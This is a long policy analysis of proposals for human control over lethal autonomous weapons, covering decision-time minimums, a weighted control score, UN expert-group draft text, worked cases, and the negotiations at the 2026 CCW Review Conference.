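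The objection therefore succeeds against a treaty that uses the phrase without defining it. It is much weaker against one that specifies the information, powers and time that control requires, since many cases would then be clear even if some remained difficult. It also applies at least as strongly to the Pentagon's undefined "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### A five-second minimum

One way to make "meaningful human control" less vague is to set a minimum decision time. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that cannot tolerate a delay.

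The group based the figure on research into how quickly people understand a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian study of combat identification. It concluded that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that extra time helps less after about seven seconds.

The same paper undermines the choice of five seconds. It describes how an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The group concludes that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less. If that is right, a five-second rule would permit decisions too fast for real control. But the West Point experiment suggests that the time needed depends on the task, because cadets resisted most wrong advice within seven or ten seconds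 when they could check a simple picture for themselves.

A second Patriot accident shows why giving operators more time is not enough. After the Tornado accident, the Army put launchers on standby so that firing would require an extra human step. An officer later ordered them back to ready status, intending only to prepare, but the system automatically engaged a friendly aircraft. The officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the order would have this effect. A longer countdown would help an officer in that position only if the screen also showed clearly that the system was about to fire.

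The rule would also allow very superficial checks. The reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets lasted four times the five-second minimum. At that minimum, one person could approve 1,000 targets in about 83 minutes.

A minimum time still has some value, because inspectors could check it in a weapon's logs and it would rule out designs that give people no chance to react. The group calls it a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee. The group would combine the rule with certification before purchase, requiring suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. Certification would help people understand the system, which a time limit cannot do, and may do more than a time limit to prevent accidents like those involving the Patriot.

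### A weighted score

Nayak and colleagues tried to measure several elements at once in October 2026. Their formula applies to autonomous cyber weapons, which attack computer systems, and scores five dimensions from 0 to 1:

score = 0.25 × Understand + 0.25 × Predict + 0.30 × Override + 0.10 × Time + 0.10 × Audit

"Audit" measures whether outsiders can review a record of what the weapon did. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, received 0.60, 0.55, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.30, for a total of 0.44. The pass mark rises with the probability that a target is civilian:

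pass mark = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-like target is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. The paper sets R at 15, a figure no court has adopted. With π at 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875. All eleven real operations studied in the paper failed, scoring from 0.19 to 0.66. An imaginary, carefully governed defensive system scored 0.91.

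The authors describe their weights as illustrative and acknowledge that a total can conceal a serious weakness. A weapon with only 0.60 for Override but full marks elsewhere would score 0.88 and pass. A weapon with zero for Time and full marks elsewhere would also pass, with 0.90, although its operators would see each action only once it was irreversible.

The pass mark also has a legal flaw. When a target is certainly civilian, the mark rises to 0.98, so a weapon with a perfect score would still pass, even though the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilian objects however well people control the weapon.

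The paper links its Understand and Predict scores to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. But a system can be predictable without responding to those reasons. For example, an army may know exactly what will set off a landmine, yet the mine will explode whether a soldier or a child steps on it.

To test whether others would reach the same scores, the authors had three separate instances of a language model apply their criteria to the imaginary system. All three scored it between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark. This close agreement suggests that the criteria are clear, but not that they measure the right things. The authors accept that it remains open whether any usable system could pass.

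To catch weaknesses that the total hides, they would also check each dimension against its own minimum. Any system that met all five minimums would also reach the pass mark, making the weighted total redundant. A law could apply the same idea without the formula by requiring enough knowledge, power and time in every attack, with an exception for defence against incoming weapons. Good testing could then reduce the supervision a weapon needs, but could not excuse an operator who knows nothing about the target.

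## Which weapons and decisions would a legal rule have to cover?

A legal rule on human control has to define the weapons it covers, ban some of them and set conditions for using the rest. The most widely agreed draft is the set of elements that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus in September 2026. It covers weapons that select their own targets but not most software that recommends targets to people, so an officer who hurriedly approved a bad recommendation would not breach it.

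### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

Most proposals would ban the autonomous weapons that cause the most concern and restrict the others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Article 36 (2025) found wide support for it. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland used it as one of three tests of the chair's late draft. The approach allows governments that want a sweeping ban and governments that own automatic guns to negotiate over one text.

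The ICRC has the most specific version. The ICRC (2026) would ban two kinds of weapon:

- Unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.
- Anti-personnel weapons, which people design or use to target humans directly.

In its August working paper, the ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an anti-personnel autonomous weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expected such weapons to spread. Police might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and armed groups or criminals might acquire them. Better recognition software would reduce the risk of unlawful attacks in combat but would not keep the weapons from criminals, so the case for the ban does not depend entirely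 on the limits of today's technology.

The anti-personnel ban depends on what triggers the weapon rather than who dies. The ICRC counts tanks and warships as acceptable targets, although they have crews. An autonomous weapon could therefore attack a tank with four soldiers inside but not a soldier standing next to it. This distinction makes more sense as protection against mistakes about people who are wounded or surrendering than as a way to stop machines killing people.

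For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2022) proposed a combination of limits:

- Targets: for example, only objects that are military by nature.
- Duration, area and scale: tight enough for a person to judge and control a specific attack.
- Setting: for example, only places without civilians or civilian objects.
- Supervision: people must be able to supervise the weapon effectively, and to intervene and deactivate it in time.

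The ICRC sets no maximum number of minutes or square kilometres. That avoids arbitrary figures, but one army could limit a weapon to ten minutes, another could limit the same weapon to ten hours, and both could claim to comply.

### The central sentence on control

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that autonomous weapons complied with international law. The chair later proposed "control and human judgment" instead.

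Israel welcomed the change, according to a United Nations transcript, because the old phrase could suggest that people had to control the weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that "human" now described only the judgment, which could imply that a machine might control itself. Belgium said that even the old phrase was a compromise for countries that had wanted "meaningful human control". In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both words. The new order seems to have stayed, since the chair used it when presenting the adopted report.

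States also disagreed about what people must be able to do after launch. The chair proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's expected effects that it would be lawful. Pakistan warned that a commander could then satisfy the clause with an honest prediction, even with no way to restrain the weapon afterwards. Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgment for as long as the weapon was operating. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, and Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call it back.

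Norway argued that the law sometimes requires a new judgment when circumstances change, and that people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon whenever it does. Under this reading, a gun crew would not need a veto over every shot at an incoming missile, but a commander whose drone searches farmland for four hours probably would need some way to stop it if a village in the area came under attack. Norway's wording is the best of these proposals because it requires the power to intervene only where the law requires a new judgment, although states would still dispute when that is.

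### The measures that give effect to control

Beneath the central sentence, the draft listed practical measures. States at the September session sought to change almost all of them.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Changes sought in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics | United States: assess expected effects, including harm to civilians, instead of legal obligations. Israel: keep only the chain of command. |
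| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Norway and Nigeria: restore the number of engagements, which the chair had cut. China: keep only target types. |
| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Israel: forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law. Belgium: specify that the human must be operating the system. |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation | United States: only where feasible, once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose. China: build in such mechanisms "as needed". |
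| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | ICRC: restore the limit to objects that are military by nature, which had disappeared from the draft. |

The number of engagements matters because a weapon can strike many times even in a small area on a short mission. Norway argued that a cap on engagements would make a weapon stop until it was authorised again. For example, a drone carrying ten small bombs might be allowed to drop two before someone checked the results.

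The clause on mission parameters determines whether a weapon may widen its own search. Israel's wording would allow this as long as the result was lawful. Belgium worried instead that an employee of the manufacturer might approve the change remotely. According to the United Nations, Turkey stated for the record on the last day that it understands the clause to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters a human has already authorised. If "self-protection" includes a drone shooting at whoever fires on it, that reading could permit attacks on people nobody selected.

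States also disagreed about whether the measures were duties or suggestions. The ICRC said in the United Nations debate that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, although the details will vary. Canada, Israel and Finland regarded them as examples. The United States took a middle position, saying that a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians are always necessary. It also found one clause too weak because it required only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, when the law requires them to do so where necessary. But the United States would have required intervention and deactivation only where feasible, which gives an army little reason to buy weapons that allow either.

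### What the adopted version left out

On 3 September, the chair removed a clause under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which is treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers.

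More cuts followed in the last two days, and the final version dropped references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The cuts remove much of what the ICRC would need for its ban on unpredictable weapons. However, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told a later meeting that the measures still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. An army could meet that requirement through testing without being able to explain how the software recognises a target.

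Human Rights Watch reports that the text now refers only to humanitarian law, but this cut may be smaller than it appears. The chair described the standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase that the United States had proposed and that Norway understood to include human rights law wherever that law applies in war.

### Defining the weapon

The adopted definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers any system "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with fatal results without a human operator intervening. Because of the words "capable of", a drone with an automatic mode falls within the definition even if it normally waits for approval, so a state could not evade the rule by making approval the default setting. Israel had wanted a closer link to the functions that characterise the system, but the chair recorded that a weapon's purpose and primary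 function do not matter.

The reference to loss of life was a compromise. Israel and Greece wanted the definition to mention lethal force, while Belgium feared that this would leave out cyber weapons and weapons designed to injure. Lundgren and Wood think the result is still too broad, because even a weapon designed to hit only objects can kill people, for example when debris from an intercepted missile falls on them. That breadth does little harm in a treaty's restrictions on weapons, since crews can comply with sensible limits, but it would matter more in a ban.

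The December draft described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The advocacy group Article 36 had warned in 2025 that similar wording could imply that everything had to be in one physical unit. On 31 August 2026 the chair proposed referring to components that "operate together", and several states agreed. The change matters for networks such as Britain's Digital Targeting Web, in which a sensor, a computer and a missile may be many kilometres apart.

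The definition excludes weapons whose users have chosen the specific target or group. Norway gave examples in a United Nations transcript. A vehicle with a known number plate is a specific target, and a convoy moving down a particular road is a specific group. Three named fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not a group, so a weapon sent to find all three is still covered.

But a person can choose a target long before the weapon reaches it. Suppose an officer picks out one military truck and a drone spends two hours looking for it. At 40 kilometres an hour, the truck could be 80 kilometres away by then and parked beside a market. The chair suggested excluding a weapon from the definition only if people had also determined the moment of engagement. Israel objected that the essential question was who chose the target. China said the change would extend the definition to many older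 weapons that their victims set off, and Singapore argued that nobody can determine the exact circumstances of an attack in advance. The chair's recorded explanation of the final clause deals with who chose the targets but does not mention timing. The officer's drone may therefore fall outside the definition, although the ordinary duty to take precautions would still apply.

### Decision-support systems

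Most decision-support software falls outside the definition because a person intervenes between the recommendation and the strike. The group's drafts do not specify how much that person has to do. The December version called for states to reduce automation bias, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. It therefore left out the officers most exposed to that bias, who routinely accept or reject a computer's suggestions. The ICRC's two proposed bans also apply only to autonomous weapons, so they have the same gap.

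Drafters could partly close this gap by treating the sensors, software and weapon as a single system whenever a strike goes ahead unless somebody objects. Components that "operate together" without human intervention arguably meet the definition already. This approach would cover a targeting network that ran "human by exception", the phrase on the leaked British slides, but not one in which an officer clicks "approve" every five seconds.

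To cover that officer, a rule has to govern the decision to approve a target. A treaty could require anyone who approves a target to see the evidence and its date, have enough time to check it, and have the power to reject the target. The rule would apply whether the recommendation came from software, an analyst or an old database. The people who approved the strike on the school in Minab would have had to check how old the intelligence was, whatever the Maven system had recommended.

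The alternative is to regulate the software itself, but it is hard to decide which software to cover. A rule limited to programs that rank targets would miss the mistranslated text message in the Airwars story, while a rule covering everything that affects a strike would include maps, translation tools and weather forecasts. A duty on the person who approves a strike avoids this problem but faces a political one. The experts' mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, and governments that resist new rules for those weapons are unlikely to welcome new rules for all targeting.

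### An exemption for defence

Almost every army that owns an automatic gun would want to keep it, so drafters must either exempt these guns or write rules that the guns can meet. An exemption for "defensive" weapons would be too wide, because it would cover guns that fire at anyone who approaches a fence as well as guns that shoot down missiles. The group also declined to use purpose as a test in its definition, so a general exemption for defence would be hard to fit into the text.

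The ICRC's model needs no exemption for weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, because the missiles are military by nature and a ship's crew can limit when and in which directions its gun may fire. Armies already used such weapons within similar limits in 2019, according to an ICRC statement to the talks. A strict rule requiring a human in the loop would need an exemption, and the safest one would name the targets, such as incoming missiles, rockets and shells, instead of the weapon's purpose.

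### Control at the design stage, and who exercises it

Israel told the experts that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings and the planning of the mission, without supervising it continuously. Britain also favoured a broad view and warned that focusing on one point in a weapon's life could miss important forms of governance. Sri Lanka called the words "directly or indirectly" a legal loophole, because they could reduce human control to programming before the mission. Nigeria could accept indirect control if it still allowed informed human judgment.

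Design affects control, because an engineer who leaves out a stop button takes that option away from every later user. But engineers do not know which village the weapon will fly over or who will be there. A sensible rule would therefore require both control at the design stage and human judgment about the particular attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) argued that the measures covering a weapon's whole life should become binding, but the adopted text no longer refers to design and development. If states may count good design as a form of control, they can take credit for it without having any duty to design weapons well.

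A rule also has to identify the people who exercise control. The December draft referred to "those responsible" for using the weapon. The United States objected that the people able to limit a weapon's effects may not be the people responsible for its use. A joint proposal from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security used a phrase from existing law, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That phrase suits judgments about an attack because armies already train people to apply it. It does not cover the engineer who sets a recognition threshold or the official who accepts the weapon into service, so a treaty would need separate duties for them.

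### Records and checks

Nobody can enforce limits on area or time without knowing what limits the user set. The December draft called for understandable controls, training and internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents, but listed no records that armies had to keep. The July draft required weapons to be traceable, but the adopted text dropped that word.

A treaty could base its record-keeping duty on the measures it requires. For each mission, an army would record who activated the weapon, the target profile, the permitted area and time, the software version, and any later change and who authorised it. When someone approves a target from a list, the useful records are the evidence on their screen, how long they spent on it, and how often they have rejected recommendations. An officer who had approved 2,000 targets and rejected none would deserve attention even if the records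 were complete.

The December draft left weapons reviews to each state and made sharing review practices voluntary, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. To check compliance, other governments would have to rely mostly on wreckage and video. A video of a drone hitting a soldier does not show whether a pilot was steering it, so a recovered drone with no radio or cable would be much better evidence that an army had broken a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Limits on time and area exist only in a weapon's settings, so outsiders might have to capture a weapon to learn of them.

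### A ship's gun facing missiles

Suppose a warship's crew expects an attack and switches the gun to automatic. Ten minutes later five missiles appear, and the gun fires at each one without further approval from the crew.

A strict in-the-loop rule forbids this use of the automatic mode, because the crew approved the firing before there were any targets. The rule would permit the firing if the crew had first seen the five missiles on radar and then authorised the gun to destroy them, since one engagement can cover a defined group of targets. The US standard permits the automatic mode and doesn't require senior review of the gun as long as an operator supervises it. The ICRC's model permits the mode within limits, which in a busy strait might mean blocking the gun from firing towards an airliner's route.

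The UN text covers the gun, which can kill people, and has no general exemption for defence. It leaves open whether switching on automatic mode is enough human judgment for every shot that follows, and when someone has to reconsider that decision.

### A loitering munition with a jammed link

A loitering munition is a drone that circles while it waits for a target and then dives into it. Suppose an enemy jams its radio link after the operator has selected a particular tank. The drone may finish the attack under a strict in-the-loop rule, the US standard, and the ICRC's model, which treats a weapon as autonomous only when the user does not choose the specific target. The UN text probably does not apply, because a person chose the specific target.

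If the drone is still searching, the strict rule requires it to abort, but the US standard permits it to continue if the weapon has passed senior review and the commander made an appropriate judgment before launch. The ICRC's model accepts tanks as targets but also calls for supervision and timely intervention, which the operator cannot provide while the link is jammed. The ICRC's published limits do not settle whether the drone must stop when the link fails or may continue for a few minutes until a timer shuts it down. If the drone is searching for soldiers instead of tanks, the ICRC would ban it.

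The UN text covers the searching drone but sets no maximum duration and does not ban targeting people. It also does not settle whether the drone must end its mission if it loses the link. The American proposal to require intervention only where feasible would let it continue.

### A target list approved in seconds

In the last case, software ranks 50 buildings as enemy positions. An officer spends five seconds approving each one, just over four minutes in total, and crewed aircraft bomb them that night.

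The strict in-the-loop rule permits this because a person approved every engagement. It might also permit the officer to approve the whole list with one click, if a list counts as a defined group of targets. Drafters could prevent that by requiring the targets in a group to be close together in place and time, as in Norway's example of the convoy. The US directive does not normally cover the software, and the aircraft have human crews. The ICRC's model and the UN text have no specific rule for this case. Existing law requires the officer to take feasible precautions, but it sets no minimum time and does not list what the officer must see.

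| Case | Strict in-the-loop rule | US judgment standard | ICRC model | UN text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun switched to automatic before missiles appear | Forbids | Permits under supervision | Permits within limits | Covers it; no answer on how long one activation is enough |
| Jammed munition, tank already selected | Permits | Permits | Permits | Probably outside; no clear answer if the strike comes hours later |
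| Jammed munition still searching for tanks | Forbids | Permits after senior review | No clear answer: lawful type of target, but nobody can intervene | Covers it; no answer on whether it must stop |
| Jammed munition still searching for soldiers | Forbids | Permits after senior review | Forbids | Covers it; no ban on targeting people, and no answer on whether it must stop |
| Target list approved in seconds | Permits | Permits; the directive does not normally cover the software | No specific rule | Outside; no minimum time or information |

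The strict rule forbids the ship's gun, even though the gun may endanger nobody but the attacker. An exemption for fire at incoming weapons would fix this. The rule also permits an officer to approve a list of targets in a hurry, which could destroy 50 buildings full of civilians. To address that, the law would have to place a separate duty on the approving officer, and neither the ICRC's proposals nor the UN text yet contains one.

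## How far have states got towards a treaty?

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 but have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told their experts to write an "instrument" by 2028 and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. Most governments that took a position wanted to go further, but Russia refused, and the United States had proposed something weaker. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

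### How the CCW talks began

The CCW dates from 1980, and states expand it by adding protocols, each with rules for one category of weapon. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that it has five protocols and that one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. The newest existing protocol, on explosive remnants of war, is from 2003.

The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then created the Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft good enough to start negotiating.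 At their next annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes, the parties skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. A year later the experts adopted their elements by consensus, and more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from them.

Human Rights Watch (2022) predicted that the CCW would not produce a treaty. It blamed the parties' lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines, threats to outsiders' participation, and above all the need for consensus, which lets any party block a decision.

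The consensus rule also has a serious defence, which is that a text accepted by every military power is more likely to restrain the armies that own the weapons. Japan made this argument to the UN in 2024, saying that rules on these weapons could only be effective if all the relevant states took part, including those with advanced technology.

But consensus is needed only to adopt a protocol, and each state then decides whether to join. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, so some CCW members never accepted it. Russia could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then stay out of it. Its effort to prevent one suggests that it expects such a protocol to affect states that do not join.

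### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, and no state has a veto, but its resolutions on weapons do not bind governments. Drafts on disarmament go first to a vote in the First Committee, where every UN member has a seat. The full Assembly then votes on them, usually in December.

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | General Assembly: for |
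|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164 |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | – |

The UN's first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons came in 2023 (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that were open to all states, including those outside the CCW (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). Many governments used those talks to call for a treaty (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

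Small changes in the totals mean little, because some delegations miss either the committee vote or the full Assembly vote. In 2024, the yes votes rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the Assembly when five countries that had not recorded a yes in committee, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In 2025, the full Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

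The vote of 29 October 2026 was the most directly relevant to the CCW. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the resolution as a call for the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". 163 states voted for the resolution, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary text, so a government could vote yes without wanting new law. The vote therefore shows wide support for negotiating, and somewhat less for a binding result.

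António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked states in 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026. He and the president of the ICRC repeated their appeal in August 2026. By then, the CCW could do no more before the deadline than agree to start negotiating.

### Three proposals for the Review Conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Before it opened, the parties had three main proposals for what should follow the experts' work.

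Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of repeating the earlier discussions. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee handling the issue, suggested allowing two years.

The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents, describes the American argument that governments could revise a voluntary text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also repeated its arguments that autonomy can spare civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new law.

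A treaty can take years to ratify, but states can easily weaken a text that is easy to revise, as the United States did with its Political Declaration in 2023.

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer (Peru) | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
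| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The adopted mandate combines the deadline from Schialer's proposal with the number of meeting days from the American one. This gives the experts 20 days in total, fewer than any of the three proposals would have.

### Russia's objections

Observers such as the European Union have long spoken at CCW meetings. The day before the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge this practice. Russia began with that procedural challenge on the opening day and blocked the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

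The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also did not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the usual purpose of a review conference. Discussion of the mandate continued in closed meetings.

Russia repeated its view that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. According to Jurist, a legal news service, it also pointed to an earlier paper in which it had argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to accept any negotiations.

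The final two days show what that position did to the text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports these stages:

- By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
- On Friday afternoon a new version proposed a "framework protocol". Few people seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols.
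- During the night, supporters of a treaty accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but it no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference ended shortly before 5:00, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

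Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked negotiations. Jurist names both Russia and the United States. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo, which singles out the United States among the opponents. The final document does not name anyone.

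Løvold favours a treaty and relied partly on unnamed diplomats, but his order of events helps reconcile these accounts. Russia seems to have rejected the last version that contained the word "negotiate". The American working paper had already rejected a binding protocol as the goal, so a clear treaty mandate would probably have failed even if Russia had accepted it. It is much less certain whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 text.

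### China, Israel and the large European states

China's abstention in October put it between the two camps. It says autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control, but it did not support the call to negotiate. Abstaining left China free to join a later process without committing it to one.

Israel voted no, and its view that the measures in the experts' draft are only examples is hard to combine with a detailed treaty.

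Britain, France and Germany did not vote against the October resolution, and none of them sponsored the seven-state proposal, although three EU countries did. The parties negotiated the mandate behind closed doors, so it is difficult to say how much Britain, France and Germany would each have agreed to.

Their existing positions are compatible with a protocol that lets commanders exercise control by setting a weapon's limits before launch. If the protocol required people to be able to stop the weapon after launch, Britain at least would have to change its policy.

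Public opinion is unlikely to be holding these governments back. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons, and support was similarly strong in France and Germany. The question was too general to show whether people would still support a treaty if it meant their own forces lost an advantage.

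### What the mandate requires

The experts must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. As in 2023, the parties left open what kind of instrument it would be. The experts are to specify how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and what measures would help armies comply, and to consider whether the law needs codifying and developing.

They will meet in Geneva on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Their chair will brief the parties' annual meeting on 10–12 November, and their report is due at the 2028 annual meeting. They must use the report to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a "binding protocol".

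The mandate leaves the main disputes open:

- Legal force: the experts have to agree on their recommendation by consensus, so any state that opposes a protocol in 2028 can prevent them from recommending one. The parties would then have to agree by consensus to adopt it.
- Prohibitions: the mandate does not promise any. The ICRC told the conference that the experts had failed to agree on any, and that negotiators still had to settle its two proposed bans.
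- New law: because the experts will only "consider" whether to develop the law, they could finish with a text that restates existing duties.
- Failure: if they cannot agree by 2028, the parties have no fallback. They could extend the talks again or let them lapse.

### Why the Swiss presidency and the campaigners disagreed

Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward". The ministry and the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, argued that the consensus rule had put an immediate treaty mandate out of reach. The new mandate does go further than the 2023 one, which gave the experts three years to assemble elements for a possible instrument. They now have two years to write the instrument itself, and the parties have for the first time told them to recommend whether it should be binding.

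The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but thought the large majority in favour had sent a strong signal. The result failed the standard Stop Killer Robots had set before the conference, when it called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". The campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using the technology.

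The Swiss compared the outcome with the previous mandate, and the campaigners compared it with what most states had asked for. Both descriptions are accurate. More important, the mandate gives Russia and the United States no new reason to accept in 2028 what they refused in 2026. Its main practical value is that it will probably produce a full draft, which other states could use even if the CCW rejects it.

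### What the count of 98 states measures

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the figure that many reports repeated, based on a tally of states' positions by the campaign's monitors. The title describes all 98 states as supporters, but Jurist describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, so the figure includes some governments that were willing to negotiate without being committed to the outcome.

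Nobody voted on the question, and a state that the campaign counted as open to a treaty might still reject a ban on weapons that target people. Such counts can also include countries with no say in the CCW. Of the 76 states that Human Rights Watch counted in favour of negotiations in September, 70 were parties to the CCW.

Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm, lists 130 countries that have at some time signalled support for a treaty. In October, 163 states voted to negotiate an instrument of any kind. The count of 98 is the most useful of these figures for judging who might join a treaty soon, because states had to take a position at the conference where the decision was due. It is more likely to be too high than too low.

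### A majority route inside the CCW

States could avoid another closed-door veto by using Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. Stop Killer Robots explains that the UN secretary-general then asks all parties for their views, and that if at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference open to every state follows.

If the count of 98 is roughly right, supporters have enough votes to call that conference, but getting a protocol from it would be harder. Opponents would probably argue that the conference must also work by consensus, as CCW meetings have done so far. That dispute could take up the whole conference, as Russia's objection to observers took up the first days in November. Supporters could still force an open debate on a treaty, and governments would have to put their answers in writing.

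### A separate treaty, as with landmines

The parties to the CCW agreed on tighter rules for landmines in 1996 but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines, and they signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway led a similar process that ended in a 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives. In both cases, the states that wanted a ban could write it without needing the agreement of the others.

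The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined neither treaty, but Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that a treaty can influence states outside it by setting norms and stigmatising a weapon. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016 and cited the political difficulty of getting sales approved, although the United States had never joined the ban. But in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stockpile to Ukraine. Stigma seems to have hurt the trade in these weapons without preventing their use in a major war.

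Stigma would probably be weaker for autonomous weapons than for landmines. A landmine leaves a recognisable wound, but wreckage may not show whether a drone had a pilot. Major armies also expect more from autonomy than they did from mines.

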